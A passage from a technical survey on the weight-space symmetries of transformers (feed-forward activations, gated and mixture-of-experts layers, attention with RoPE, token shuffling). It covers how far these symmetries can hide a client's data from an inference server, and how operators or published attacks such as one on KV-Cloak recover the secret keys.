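φ(z_1 A_1j + ... + z_m A_mj) = φ(z_1) B_1j + ... + φ(z_m) B_mj
```

Suppose φ is smooth, and differentiate both sides with respect to z_i and then with respect to a different coordinate z_k. Each term on the right contains only one coordinate, so the right side becomes zero:

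```
A_ij · A_kj · φ''(z_1 A_1j + ... + z_m A_mj) = 0
```

If A_ij and A_kj were both non-zero, the sum in brackets would take every real value as z varies. Then φ'' would be zero everywhere, making φ a straight line. So for any curved φ, each column of A has at most one non-zero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries lie in different rows, and A is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

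ReLU has a kink at zero and no second derivative there. Godfrey and colleagues therefore differentiate only once:

```
A_ij · φ'(z_1 A_1j + ... + z_m A_mj) = B_ij · φ'(z_i)
```

If two entries A_ij and A_kj in the same column were non-zero, we could fix z_i at a value where φ' is non-zero, and changing z_k would then change the left side for some values but never the right side. This argument works for every non-constant, non-linear function that is differentiable except at finitely many points, including ReLU and LeakyReLU.

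Here is what happens to z = (1, −1) under the 45-degree rotation R = [0.71, 0.71], [−0.71, 0.71]:

```
rotate, then GeLU:     (1.414, 0)         →   (1.303, 0)
GeLU, then rotate:     (0.841, −0.159)    →   (0.707, 0.483)
```

The results differ, which rules out B = R but no other matrix. The unit vectors leave only one possible B, because GeLU(0) is 0 and GeLU(1) is 0.841. It is GeLU(R)/0.841, which has rows [0.64, 0.64] and [−0.20, 0.64]. For the input (1, −1), GeLU gives (0.841, −0.159), and multiplying this by B gives (0.570, 0.436) instead of the required (1.303, 0), so no B works for all inputs.

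Retraining the later layers does not fully make up for a rotation either. Godfrey and colleagues applied a random matrix just before one of the activations in a small image-recognition network with ReLU. They froze everything up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix came from the intertwiner group than when it was a random rotation.

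Some activation functions allow rotations. Zhao and colleagues list the radial ones, which multiply the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length. RMSNorm without gains has this form. Radial activations are common in networks built to respect the symmetries of geometric data, but ReLU, GeLU and the other functions in the table are not radial.

### The remaining scale

Once A has one non-zero entry per column, the matrix equation splits into separate equations φ(az) = bφ(z), one for each hidden unit. For GeLU, the first two terms of the Taylor series at zero are enough to find a:

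```
GeLU(z)     =  z/2  +  z²/√(2π)  + ...
GeLU(az)    =  a·z/2  +  a²·z²/√(2π)  + ...
b·GeLU(z)   =  b·z/2  +  b·z²/√(2π)  + ...
```

The first terms agree only if a = b, and the second terms only if a² = b. So a² = a, and since a is not zero, a = 1. The same argument works for SiLU, which multiplies z by its sigmoid and whose series begins z/2 + z²/4, so only permutations pass through either function.

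ReLU also allows positive scaling, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any a > 0. For example, the matrix A with rows [0, 5] and [2, 0] swaps two coordinates and scales them, so it takes z = (3, −2) to (−4, 15). Applying ReLU gives (0, 15), which is also ReLU(z)A = (3, 0)A. Theus and colleagues likewise find only permutations for GeLU and a larger group for piecewise linear functions such as ReLU.

GeLU looks much like ReLU, but scaling its units introduces far too much error for a method meant to leave the model's output unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues estimated this error for a standard normal input X. For large a, the root-mean-square difference between GeLU(aX) and a·GeLU(X) is about 0.127a. After the client divides by a, an error of about 0.127 remains, which is about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of GeLU(X), 0.65.

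Sign flips fail for ReLU, GeLU and SiLU because, as Sweeney notes, none of them is odd. All three satisfy

```
φ(−z) = φ(z) − z
```

so a flipped unit is off by exactly z. W_2 receives only the output of φ and cannot add z back. (A client could flip a whole set of units if their errors happened to cancel in W_2, but there is no reason to expect this of trained weights.)

The table is slightly too strict for the sigmoid. Because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output and adds a constant, which a layer's output bias can absorb. The definition of the intertwiner group doesn't include a bias, but in a layer that has one, signed permutations pass through the sigmoid, as they do through tanh.

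### More hidden units than inputs

The proof lets z take any value in m dimensions. In a transformer, z is N W_1, where a row of N has only d coordinates and m is usually larger than d, so z stays in a d-dimensional subspace. Other keys might therefore work too. According to Sweeney, Sussmann ruled this out in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer by proving that the function determines the weights up to permutations and sign flips of the hidden units, provided that no unit is redundant.

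For GeLU, repeated differentiation gives a similar result. Let w_1, ..., w_m be the columns of W_1, no two of them parallel, and let a be the column that the server uses for one of its hidden units, after the residual key has cancelled. For a normalized token vector x, the condition on this unit is

```
φ(x·a) = b_1 φ(x·w_1) + ... + b_m φ(x·w_m)
```

Suppose a is not parallel to any w_i. Then for each i there is a direction perpendicular to w_i but not to a, and differentiating along it removes the i-th term. After m such steps, the right side is zero and the left side is a non-zero multiple of the m-th derivative of φ. GeLU would then have to be a polynomial, which it is not, so a must be a multiple of some w_k. Applying the same argument to the other terms one at a time shows that their coefficients are zero. This leaves the equation for a single scale, which can be solved with the Taylor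 series as before.

### Running GeLU on a rotated residual stream

A model with GeLU can still run on a rotated residual stream, because the first feed-forward matrix removes the rotation before the activation function. Let Q be the residual key and P the inner permutation, and assume that the client has already absorbed the gains into W_1:

```
the server has            NQ
times Q^T W_1 P           NQ · Q^T W_1 P  =  N W_1 P  =  zP
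activation                φ(zP)  =  φ(z)P
times P^T W_2 Q           φ(z)P · P^T W_2 Q  =  φ(z) W_2 Q
```

The example from above shows this in numbers. Let W_1 and W_2 be identity matrices, so that the layer only applies GeLU, and let P be the swap. For the input (1, −1) the server computes

```
(1.414, 0)   →   (−1, 1)   →   (−0.159, 0.841)   →   (0.707, 0.483)
```

and returns the rotated version of the correct output (0.841, −0.159).

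The drawback is that the server works with the true values of the hidden units, because the inner key only changes their order. ConjFormer uses a separate permutation in every block. Yukhimchuk and colleagues write that the server never sees unrotated intermediate results other than the attention logits. For the hidden units, this is accurate only if a permutation counts as a rotation.

For an unmodified open model, the operator can work out the permutation by comparing the uploaded parameters with the public ones. This works even though the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units per block, and the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. GPT-2's first feed-forward matrix comes with a bias b_1, which the client has to upload as b_1 P. The operator can sort the public and uploaded biases and read off the permutation wherever the values are distinct. Llama models have no such bias,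 but multiplying W_1 by a rotation does not change the lengths of its columns, so the operator can match columns by length instead.

Once the operator knows P, they can also compute the residual key Q. They then have both Q^T W_1 and W_1, which determine Q because W_1 normally has d independent rows. One block is enough, because the whole residual stream uses the same key. A client who uploads the unmodified weights of an open model in this way is therefore relying on a permutation that sorting can reveal.

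Fine-tuning makes the matching harder, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues rely on this. But the weight-matching attacks in their experiments used only the query and key matrices, so the low recovery rates they report do not measure how well the feed-forward permutations resist matching.

The positive scales that ReLU allows add little protection. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) compares networks whose hidden units differ in order and scale. It subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of inputs, divides by the unit's standard deviation, and computes the angles between the resulting vectors. These angles do not depend on the order, scale or sign of the units. An operator could do the same with hidden activations from many tokens and learn which tokens resemble one another, without recovering the key.

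### Gated layers

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU:

```
FFN(N) = ( SiLU(N W_gate) ⊙ N W_up ) W_down
```

The symbol ⊙ stands for entrywise multiplication. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) points out that a rotation of the hidden coordinates passes through neither SiLU nor the entrywise product. A permutation passes through both if the client applies it to both W_gate and W_up and reorders the rows of W_down to match. The same holds if the gate uses another activation function.

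The up projection also allows scales and signs, because no activation function acts on it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the rule: multiply W_up on the right by any invertible diagonal matrix, and W_down on the left by its inverse. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that each unit's contribution to the output stays exactly the same, as long as an up-projection bias, if there is one, gets the same factor. Take two hidden units whose gate inputs are (1, −1) and whose up values are (2, 3). The client swaps them and multiplies the swapped up values by −2 and 0.5:

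```
                     original            under the key
SiLU of the gate     (0.731, −0.269)     (−0.269, 0.731)
up values            (2, 3)              (−6, 1)
product              (1.462, −0.807)     (1.614, 0.731)
```

Dividing the second product by −2 and 0.5 gives (−0.807, 1.462), the original product with its entries swapped. The adjusted W_down does this division.

Nothing more general passes if the gate inputs g and up values u can vary freely. Let the client use a key A on the gate and a key C on the up projection. For one output coordinate j, compare the factors that multiply u_k on the two sides:

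```
SiLU(g_1 A_1j + ... + g_m A_mj) · C_kj = SiLU(g_k) · B_kj
```

Because C is invertible, column j of C has a non-zero entry C_kj. For that k, the left side may depend only on g_k, so A_kj is the only non-zero entry in column j of A. If column j of C had a second non-zero entry, the only non-zero entry in column j of A would have to be in two rows at once, so A and C share one permutation. The Taylor argument forces the gate's scale to be 1, but the up projection's scale can be any non-zero number.

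*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes the same point about the gate and adds a comparison with ReLU. Both kinds of layer have one free scale per hidden unit, but a plain ReLU layer has it between W_1 and W_2, and a SwiGLU layer between W_up and W_down. (A gated layer with ReLU in its gate would allow positive scales there as well.)

ConjFormer only permutes the hidden units and does not use these extra scales and signs. Adding them would hide the up values, but the server would still see the gate values unscaled. In each block, LLaMA2-7b computes 11,008 gate values per token from a normalized vector with 4,096 coordinates, so an operator who knows the permutation and the public weights can solve for that vector from the gate values alone.

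### Reordering the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a block contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small matrix, the router, computes one score per expert. The server picks the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

The client can reorder the experts if it reorders the columns of the router matrix in the same way. Suppose three experts have scores (2, 1, −1) and k is 2. The first two experts get weights 0.731 and 0.269. If the client moves the third expert to the front, the scores become (−1, 2, 1), and the same two experts get the same weights in their new positions. This works because top-k selection and softmax are equivariant under reordering, and the final sum does not depend on the order. Each expert can also have its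 own inner permutation.

The client can also add the same vector to every column of the router matrix. This shifts all the scores for a token by the same amount, which leaves the choice and the weights unchanged. For example, scores of (7, 6, 4) give the same result as (2, 1, −1).

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that reordering and the common shift are the only symmetries of the routing step, under certain conditions. If every token uses all the experts, two conditions suffice: no two experts compute the same function, and no two differences between router columns are equal. Top-k selection with k of at least 2 needs stricter conditions, including that any two experts give different outputs somewhere in every region of the input space, however small. Experts built with ReLU can violate this, since two different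 ReLU networks may agree on a whole region. Top-k selection also leaves an expert's behaviour undetermined on inputs for which the router never picks it. For k = 1 the softmax weight is always 1, so the client could also multiply all the scores by a positive number.

Ties are an exception to the reordering rule. Tran and colleagues break them in favour of the expert with the lower number, so renumbering can change which expert a tied token goes to. They therefore state the result for inputs whose scores all differ. If no two experts have identical router weights, this restriction excludes only a negligible set of inputs.

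Although 64 experts have about 10^89 possible orders, an operator with the public weights can identify each expert by comparing the distances between columns of the uploaded router matrix with those in the public one. Neither a rotation of the stream nor a common shift changes these distances, as long as the client has absorbed the gains. Even without the public weights, the operator can see which tokens the model sends to the same experts, because the server has to know which experts to run for each token.

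## Attention heads: what rotary position encoding leaves free

The feed-forward layer has an activation function between its two weight matrices, which limits the secret transformations it can use to little more than permutations. An attention head has no such function between its query and key matrices, which are multiplied together in the scores, or between its value and output matrices. It can therefore use much more general secret transformations, except between the queries and keys when the model applies RoPE there.

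### One key cancels and two new ones enter

Let T be the secret key on the residual stream, and assume that the client has absorbed the gains. For each head i the client draws two more invertible matrices, U_i and S_i, whose size is d_k, the width of a head. It uploads the matrices on the left, and the server, which holds NT, computes the products on the right:

```
queries        T^-1 W_Q,i U_i         →   Q_i U_i
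key vectors    T^-1 W_K,i U_i^-T      →   K_i U_i^-T
values         T^-1 W_V,i S_i         →   V_i S_i
output         S_i^-1 W_O,i T         →   A_i V_i W_O,i T
```

Here U^-T is the transpose of the inverse of U, and "key vectors" are the rows of K, to keep them apart from secret keys. T cancels in the first three lines and comes back in the fourth, so it places no restriction on U_i or S_i. The scores are correct because

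```
(Q_i U_i)(K_i U_i^-T)^T = Q_i U_i U_i^-1 K_i^T = Q_i K_i^T
```

The query (1, 2) and the key vector (1, 3) have a score of 7. Under the invertible matrix U = [2, 0], [1, 1] from the table of key families, the query becomes (4, 2) and the key vector becomes (0.5, 2.5), and their product is still 7. The attention weights A_i multiply the values from the left and S_i multiplies them from the right, so S_i is unchanged by attention and cancels in the output matrix. The client can also reorder the heads, because the layer adds up their outputs.

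*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that none of this is visible on the residual stream. The paper, which is about interpreting directions inside models, shows that no fixed inner product between two queries stays the same under every invertible U, although the product between a query and a key vector does.

If the projections have biases, these take the same factors: b_Q U, b_K U^-T and b_V S. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that the key and value biases are redundant in a model without RoPE. A key bias adds the same number to all the scores of one query, and softmax cancels a common shift. Because the attention weights sum to one, a value bias only adds a constant, which the output bias can absorb. A client of GPT-2, which has all these biases, could therefore replace the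 key bias with a random vector, and could shift all values by a secret vector and correct the output bias. With RoPE, only the value shift still works, because the term from the key bias then depends on the distance between the two tokens.

### Nothing else works, for generic weights

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a 2025 theorem that these are all the symmetries of an attention layer without RoPE and without biases. It has two conditions: every head matrix has full rank d_k, and no two heads of the layer have the same product W_Q,i W_K,i^T. If another layer of this kind then meets the same conditions and gives the same output on every input, it has the same number of heads, and its weights come from the first layer's by reordering the heads and choosing some U_i and S_i. In symbols, the group is

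```
S_h × (GL(d_k) × GL(d_k))^h
```

where h is the number of heads. Randomly drawn weights meet the conditions with probability one.

The second condition rules out a real exception. Two heads with the same product compute the same attention weights A, and together they contribute

```
A N (W_V,1 W_O,1 + W_V,2 W_O,2)
```

Only the sum in brackets matters, so the client could move part of one head's contribution to the other.

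The theorem also assumes that the inputs can take any value. But after a LayerNorm, the coordinates of every input sum to zero, so a client could add the same arbitrary row to every row of W_Q,i without changing the result. This hides nothing, since the operator can cancel the addition by subtracting the mean row from every row.

### What RoPE requires of the key

Older position encodings do not change the group. With absolute encodings, the client adds a vector for each position to the embeddings before applying T. ALiBi, which adds a distance penalty to each score, also works without changes, as Yukhimchuk and colleagues note, because it acts on the true scores.

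RoPE divides the d_k coordinates of a head into pairs, the rotary planes, and at position m it turns plane j by the angle m·φ_j, where

```
φ_j = 10000^(−2(j−1)/d_k)
```

In a head of width 128 the first plane turns by one radian per token, and each further plane turns about 13% more slowly than the one before. The last needs some 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Write R_m for the matrix that turns all the planes at position m. A query q at position m and a key vector k at position n then have the score

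```
(q R_m)(k R_n)^T = q R_m R_n^T k^T = q R_(m−n) k^T
```

so that only the distance between the tokens matters. The rotation now sits between U and U^-1 and keeps them from cancelling. The example from above, with a quarter turn between query and key vector, shows the effect:

```
                          query      key vector    score    score with quarter turn
no secret key             (1, 2)     (1, 3)        7        1
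U = [2, 0], [1, 1]        (4, 2)     (0.5, 2.5)    7        9
U = [1, 2], [−2, 1]       (−3, 4)    (−1, 1)       7        1
```

The first U worked without RoPE but now gives 9 instead of 1. The second one works in both columns.

To find all the matrices that work, let the client put U on the queries and any other matrix U' on the key vectors. The scores are right if U R_t U'^T = R_t for every distance t. With M = U'^-T this becomes

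```
U = R_t M R_t^-1
```

Since R_2 is R_1 applied twice, comparing t = 1 with t = 2 gives M = R_1 M R_1^-1. So M commutes with R_1, and therefore U = M and U' = U^-T, as before. (Distance zero would give U' = U^-T at once, but there the query and the key vector come from the same token and cannot vary independently.)

It remains to find the matrices that commute with R_1. Cut U into blocks of size 2 by 2, with U_jl the block that leads from plane j to plane l, and let R(φ) be the rotation of a single plane by φ. The blocks must satisfy

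```
R(φ_j) U_jl = U_jl R(φ_l)        and hence        R(φ_j)^-1 U_jl = U_jl R(φ_l)^-1
```

Every plane rotation has the property R(φ) + R(φ)^-1 = 2cos(φ)·I. Adding the two equations therefore gives

```
2cos(φ_j) U_jl = 2cos(φ_l) U_jl
```

If the two planes rotate at different speeds, U_jl must be zero, so no key can mix them. If j = l, the block must commute with a rotation of its own plane, so it has the form [a, b], [−b, a]. This matrix rotates the plane and scales it by sqrt(a² + b²). The second U in the example has a = 1 and b = 2.

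Rotary position encoding lets each rotary plane of the queries be rotated and scaled. This is the same as multiplying the plane by a non-zero complex number, so the compatible group of the queries is (C^×)^(d_k/2). The key vectors turn by the same angle and take the inverse scale. The identity is the only compatible permutation, because swapping the two coordinates of a plane reverses the direction of its turns, and exchanging two planes gives each the other's rotation speed. AloePri, a scheme for private inference, still shuffles rotary planes, so its result is approximate. The client also has to know which coordinates form a pair, because some implementations pair neighbours and others pair coordinate j with coordinate j + d_k/2.

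ConjFormer uses only the rotations, although the scales would also be available. In a model without RoPE, Yukhimchuk and colleagues draw a separate orthogonal matrix for each head. For Llama, they restrict the query-key matrices to one rotation per plane, which they describe as a sufficient choice. Scaling the planes by different amounts changes the angle between two full query vectors, but within each plane it preserves the angle between the two queries and the ratio of their lengths.

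RoPE does not touch the values, so S_i can still be any invertible matrix.

### The 2026 completeness theorem

The derivation above started from uploaded matrices of the form W_Q,i U and W_K,i U'. Tran and colleagues prove that a client gains nothing by looking for weights of some other form. For attention with RoPE, the complete group is

```
S_h × ((C^×)^(d_k/2) × GL(d_k))^h
```

The proof takes two layers with equal outputs and subtracts the second from the first, which gives one layer with twice as many heads and zero output. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns this into a sum of exponentials of polynomials. Exponentials whose exponents differ by more than a constant cannot cancel one another, even with rational functions as coefficients, so heads with different score functions cannot cancel either. Each head of the first layer must therefore have a partner in the second with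 the same scores at every distance and the same product of value and output matrices. A lemma on rotary matrices then recovers the rotation and scale of each plane.

The theorem again requires head matrices of full rank and heads with different score functions. In every head, at least one token must also have a nonzero score with itself. The lemma also requires the angles φ_j to be distinct and strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, which the standard formula guarantees.

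Tran and colleagues state the result for attention without a mask, but language models use a mask that hides later tokens from each token. The argument should still hold with the mask, because the last token in a sequence attends to all the others and the positive distances alone determine the turns and scales.

If two planes had the same frequency, the equation for U_jl would no longer force that block to be zero. Tran and colleagues remark that one then merges the planes of equal frequency, and U only has to commute with the rotation of the merged space. For two such planes, U can be any invertible 2-by-2 complex matrix, which has eight real parameters instead of four. The extreme case is coordinates that never rotate, which occur in models that apply RoPE to only part of each head. Any invertible matrix may mix these coordinates. A head that rotates 64 of its 128 coordinates would have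 64² + 64 = 4,160 free parameters for its query and key vectors.

### From 16,384 parameters to 128

The table counts the independent numbers in the secret keys of one head with d_k = 128.

| Part of the head | Any invertible key | Orthogonal keys only |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and key vectors, without RoPE | 16,384 | 8,128 |
| Queries and key vectors, with RoPE | 128 | 64 |
| Values and output, with or without RoPE | 16,384 | 8,128 |

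An invertible matrix has d_k² free entries, and an orthogonal one has d_k(d_k − 1)/2 free angles. With RoPE, each of the 64 planes contributes one angle, plus one scale if the key doesn't have to be orthogonal.

Morrow finds the same drop from d_k² to d_k by counting how many of a model's parameters affect its output. The redundancy that remains is what a client can use as a secret. Without RoPE, 1/(2h) of the query and key parameters are redundant. For LLaMA2-7b, which has 32 heads, this would be 1.6%, or 524,288 parameters per layer. Because LLaMA2-7b uses RoPE, only 4,096 parameters per layer are redundant, about 0.01%.

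This loss of freedom also matters for quantization. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) learn rotations during training that spread out extreme activations before rounding. They rotate the values but not the queries and keys, because one angle per rotary plane gives too little freedom. They also use only orthogonal matrices, because weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, does not change under a rotation but does under other invertible maps. Weight decay does not affect a client who only runs a finished model, so it gives that client no reason to give up the scales.

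The counts understate how much the drop weakens secrecy, because each plane has its own small key and an operator with the public weights can fit the planes one at a time.

### Heads that share their key vectors

Many models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share key vectors and values. Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups. The shared key vectors can carry only one factor U^-T, so all eight query heads in a group must use the matching U. The shared values can likewise carry only one S, which the client cancels in the output matrices of all eight heads. ConjFormer handles groups this way, reusing the rotation of the shared head.

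The completeness theorem also covers grouped layers, because a grouped layer is an ordinary attention layer in which some heads have equal key matrices. If two heads in a group used different matrices U, their key matrices would no longer be equal, and the server could not store them as one.

Morrow counts 8 · 128² = 131,072 free query-key parameters per layer for Llama-2-70B without RoPE, compared with 1,048,576 if every head had its own key vectors. But Llama 2 uses RoPE, and Morrow's own formula for RoPE with shared key vectors gives only 8 · 128 = 1,024.

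Grouping also restricts the order of the heads. A client may reorder the groups and the query heads within each group, but may not move a query head to another group. For Llama-2-70B this allows (8!)^9, or about 3 · 10^41, orders, compared with 10^89 for 64 independent heads.

### Normalized queries and key vectors

Some models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, also normalize each query and key vector before applying RoPE, to keep the attention scores from growing too large in training. They use RMSNorm with learned gains. These gains can't be absorbed into the next weight matrix, as they can on the residual stream, because RoPE and the score computation come next and neither has weights that the client could adjust.

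Write D for the diagonal matrix of query gains and N(q) for the normalized query. The client can multiply the query projection by a matrix A and change the gains to D'. As on the residual stream, A has to be orthogonal to pass through the normalization. After the gains, the query must carry a key U of the kind that RoPE allows:

```
N(qA) D' = N(q) A D' = N(q) D U,        so        A = D U D'^-1
```

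Take one rotary plane with gains g_1 and g_2, and let U turn it by the angle θ and scale it by c. In this plane

```
A = c · [ g_1 cos θ / g'_1,  g_1 sin θ / g'_2 ],  [ −g_2 sin θ / g'_1,  g_2 cos θ / g'_2 ]
```

The columns of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular, which requires

```
(g_1² − g_2²) · sin θ · cos θ = 0
```

If the two gains differ in size, θ must be a multiple of 90 degrees. Only quarter turns of the plane remain.

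Here is a head with a single plane, gains 2 and 1, and the query (3, 4). Normalization gives (0.85, 1.13), and the gains turn this into (1.70, 1.13). For a quarter turn, the client uploads weights that produce (−4, 3) and swaps the gains:

```
(−4, 3)   →   (−1.13, 0.85)   →   (−1.13, 1.70)
```

After a quarter turn, the result is (1.70, 1.13), as it should be. For a 45-degree turn, the new gains would have to be −2 and 1.43 for the query (3, 4) but 5 and 1.57 for the query (4, 3), so no fixed pair of gains works for both.

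The key vectors also have gains, so a plane can turn freely only if its two query gains are equal in magnitude and its two key gains are too. Sweeney's census of the residual stream found that trained gains stored at low precision sometimes coincide, so a few planes in a model may be able to turn freely.

The scale c is still available but of little use. A is orthogonal and cannot contain c, so the client has to multiply the query gains by c and divide the key-vector gains by c. An operator with the public gains can then recover c directly. The operator can also recover a sign flip in a single coordinate, which the client can undo by reversing the sign of the gain.

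In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all heads in a layer share one set of query gains. An odd number of quarter turns swaps a plane's two gains, so in any plane where the gains differ, the heads must all use an odd number or all use an even number. The only remaining choice for each head is whether to add a half turn, which gives one bit per plane per head. OLMo 2 normalizes the queries of all heads as one vector with a separate gain for each coordinate, so its heads do not constrain one another this way. In all three models, the values bypass this normalization and keep their full set of invertible keys.

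### The scores stay in the clear

U and U^-T cancel in the scores, with or without RoPE, so the server computes exactly the same attention logits and softmax weights as it would from the unscrambled text. The only exception is for the logits in a model without RoPE, where the random key bias shifts all the logits of one query by the same amount. Softmax removes this shift, so the weights are unchanged.

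Tran and colleagues prove that two attention layers with the same outputs have the same score functions, up to the order of the heads. So as long as the server runs the attention layer unmodified, a client can hide which head is which, but no choice of weights can change the scores the server sees and still give the right answer. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head of LLaMA2-7b computes 500,500 scores that the mask leaves visible. With 32 heads in each of 32 blocks, the server sees more than 500 million scores that the key does not alter.

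## Shuffling the order of tokens and relabelling the vocabulary

The keys described so far act on the coordinates of each vector. A client can also relabel the vocabulary, which works in every model. It can reorder the tokens too, by multiplying the table from the left by a permutation matrix P, but whether this works depends on how the model tracks token positions.

### Attention without positions or a mask

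Suppose the server receives PX instead of X. Normalization treats each row separately, so it returns PN. The weight matrices multiply from the right, so the queries, key vectors and values are PQ, PK and PV. For one head, with the factor 1/sqrt(d_k) left out, the server computes

```
scores      (PQ)(PK)^T          =  P (QK^T) P^T
softmax     softmax(P S P^T)    =  P softmax(S) P^T  =  P A P^T
output      (P A P^T)(P V)      =  P A V
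```

where S = QK^T. In the first line, the rows and columns of the score table change places in the same way. The second line holds because softmax divides each entry's exponential by the sum over its row, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In the third line P^T P = I, so each weight still multiplies the value it belongs to. The feed-forward layer and the additions also work row by row, so the whole block returns PY instead of Y. Self-attention without positions or a mask is therefore equivariant to token order, and the client undoes the shuffle by multiplying the result by P^T.

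The weights don't depend on P, so the client can draw a new P for every prompt. The client can also combine the shuffle with a key T that acts on the coordinates, because (PX)T = P(XT).

For general weights, no n-by-n matrix other than a permutation works. If a row mixed two tokens, the server would normalize their sum, which differs from the sum of the normalized vectors. A row that only scales a token also fails, because normalization removes the scale factor and the sublayer then adds an unscaled vector to a scaled one. Flipping a token's sign fails at the activation function, since GeLU and SiLU are not odd functions.

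### Position encodings, case by case

Shuffling also works for models with absolute position encodings, such as BERT and the original vision transformer, if the client adds the position vectors to the embeddings before shuffling. Each token's vector then includes its position, and the blocks never use the row number. Xu and colleagues make this point and also prove that training the embedding layer, including the position vectors, gives the same result with or without the shuffle.

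Shuffling the tokens caused a problem with BERT's padding mask. BERT pads short texts with empty tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the mask hides these tokens from the others. If the server applies the original mask to shuffled tokens, the mask hides the wrong ones. The client can fix this by shuffling the mask along with the tokens, which reveals to the server only which rows hold padding.

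Shuffling does not hide the token order from the server if the model uses RoPE. The client cannot apply RoPE's rotations in advance, because the query and key vectors are first computed on the server. It also cannot build the rotations into the weight matrices, because the same matrices apply to every token while the rotation angle depends on the token's position. The server therefore needs a list of positions, which reveals the original order. The client can add the same secret number to every position, since RoPE depends only on the distances between positions, but the order remains visible. The problem also affects models without a causal mask, such as ModernBERT, a successor to BERT that uses RoPE.

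Relative biases have the same effect, whether they are ALiBi's distance penalties or the learned, distance-dependent numbers that T5 adds to the scores. To process shuffled tokens, the server needs the table of biases, B, shuffled in the same way, as PBP^T. With ALiBi, the first and last tokens are the pair with the largest penalty, and the operator can order the other tokens by their distance from either one. If the biases are symmetric, the operator still has to find out which end is the beginning, which is easy once any of the text is readable.

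### The causal mask gives away the order

A model without any position encoding can still fail. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, and "later" refers to the original order. Suppose the client sends four tokens in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. In the tables below, a 1 means that the token in that row may attend to the token in that column:

```
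original mask                     shuffled mask

          1  2  3  4   sum                  3  1  4  2   sum
token 1   1  0  0  0    1         token 3   1  1  0  1    3
token 2   1  1  0  0    2         token 1   0  1  0  0    1
token 3   1  1  1  0    3         token 4   1  1  1  1    4
token 4   1  1  1  1    4         token 2   0  1  0  1    2
```

The server needs the mask on the right to compute the correct result. Its row sums are 3, 1, 4, 2, which are the original positions of the tokens. The row sums give the original positions for a sequence of any length, because the token at position m attends to exactly m tokens. So only the identity shuffle leaves the mask unchanged.

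If the client withholds the shuffled mask and the server applies the ordinary one, the output is wrong. Let all scores be equal, so that each token receives the average of the values it can attend to, and let the four tokens have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8:

```
                              token 3    token 1    token 4    token 2
correct output                4          2          5          3
shuffled, shuffled mask       4          2          5          3
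shuffled, ordinary mask       6          4          5.33       5
```

Disguising the mask would not help either. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight and every hidden token a weight of zero, so the server can count the non-zero weights in each row, unless some are so small that they round to zero. For models with masked attention, Xu and colleagues use only coordinate permutations, whose key cancels before the mask takes effect.

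The mask also lets a decoder without position encodings use word order. In the example, the last token receives 5 regardless of the order of the first three, so with a single layer their order would not affect the next word. With two layers their order matters, because the second layer works with the averages 2, 3 and 4, which depend on what each token could attend to.

Some current decoders use RoPE in most but not all layers. Llama 4 and SmolLM3 omit it in every fourth layer. In the layers without RoPE, the client can use any invertible matrix on the queries and keys, as in a model without RoPE. The client still cannot shuffle the tokens, because those layers keep the causal mask and the other layers depend on token positions.

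### Generating text with a cache

During generation, the server keeps the key vectors and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so that each new token needs only one query q. All the stored tokens are earlier than the new one, so this step needs no mask, and the order in which the server stores them does not matter:

```
softmax( q (PK)^T ) P V  =  softmax( q K^T ) V
```

This holds even with RoPE, because the server rotates the key vectors before storing them. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) uses this in KV-Cloak, a scheme that shuffles stored tokens within blocks, typically of 16, 32 or 64. The shuffle is meant to protect a cache from someone who reads it in storage. The server that computed the cache received the tokens in order, so the shuffle hides nothing from it. Sending the prompt one token at a time would avoid the mask, but the order of arrival would reveal the order of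 the text. The answer must also arrive in order, because the model computes each token from the ones before it.

*PermLLM* (2024) uses the same property of softmax in a system that also splits numbers into random-looking shares held by different parties. It reorders the h attention heads and then the n scores within each head, which gives h!(n!)^h possible arrangements. With 32 heads, there are more than 2^117 ways to order the heads alone.

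Such counts say little about security, as Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, showed by attacking KV-Cloak. KV-Cloak stores a block of b value vectors as

```
C = S P (V M + A)
```

where S and M are secret orthogonal matrices and A has a single non-zero row, a marker that helps the legitimate user decode the block. Only the shuffle P is new for each block. The attacker, who can submit prompts and read the resulting cache, sends a long text that repeats one token. In the first layer, all rows of V are then equal, so PV = V and the shuffle changes only the position of the marker. A block of 16 tokens has 16 possible outcomes instead of 16!, or about 2 · 10^13. Subtracting one outcome from another cancels the repeated token and reveals the marker and the columns of S. The attacker knows the value vector of the repeated token, which then gives M, because KV-Cloak builds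 M from rotations of separate coordinate pairs.

A text of 2,048 tokens was enough to recover the matrices in all 100 trials on one model. With the recovered matrices, Yi and colleagues identified every token in 3,000 real user prompts on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. New shuffles with the same matrices did not affect token recovery, but replacing S, M and the marker reduced it to 0.4% until they repeated the calibration.

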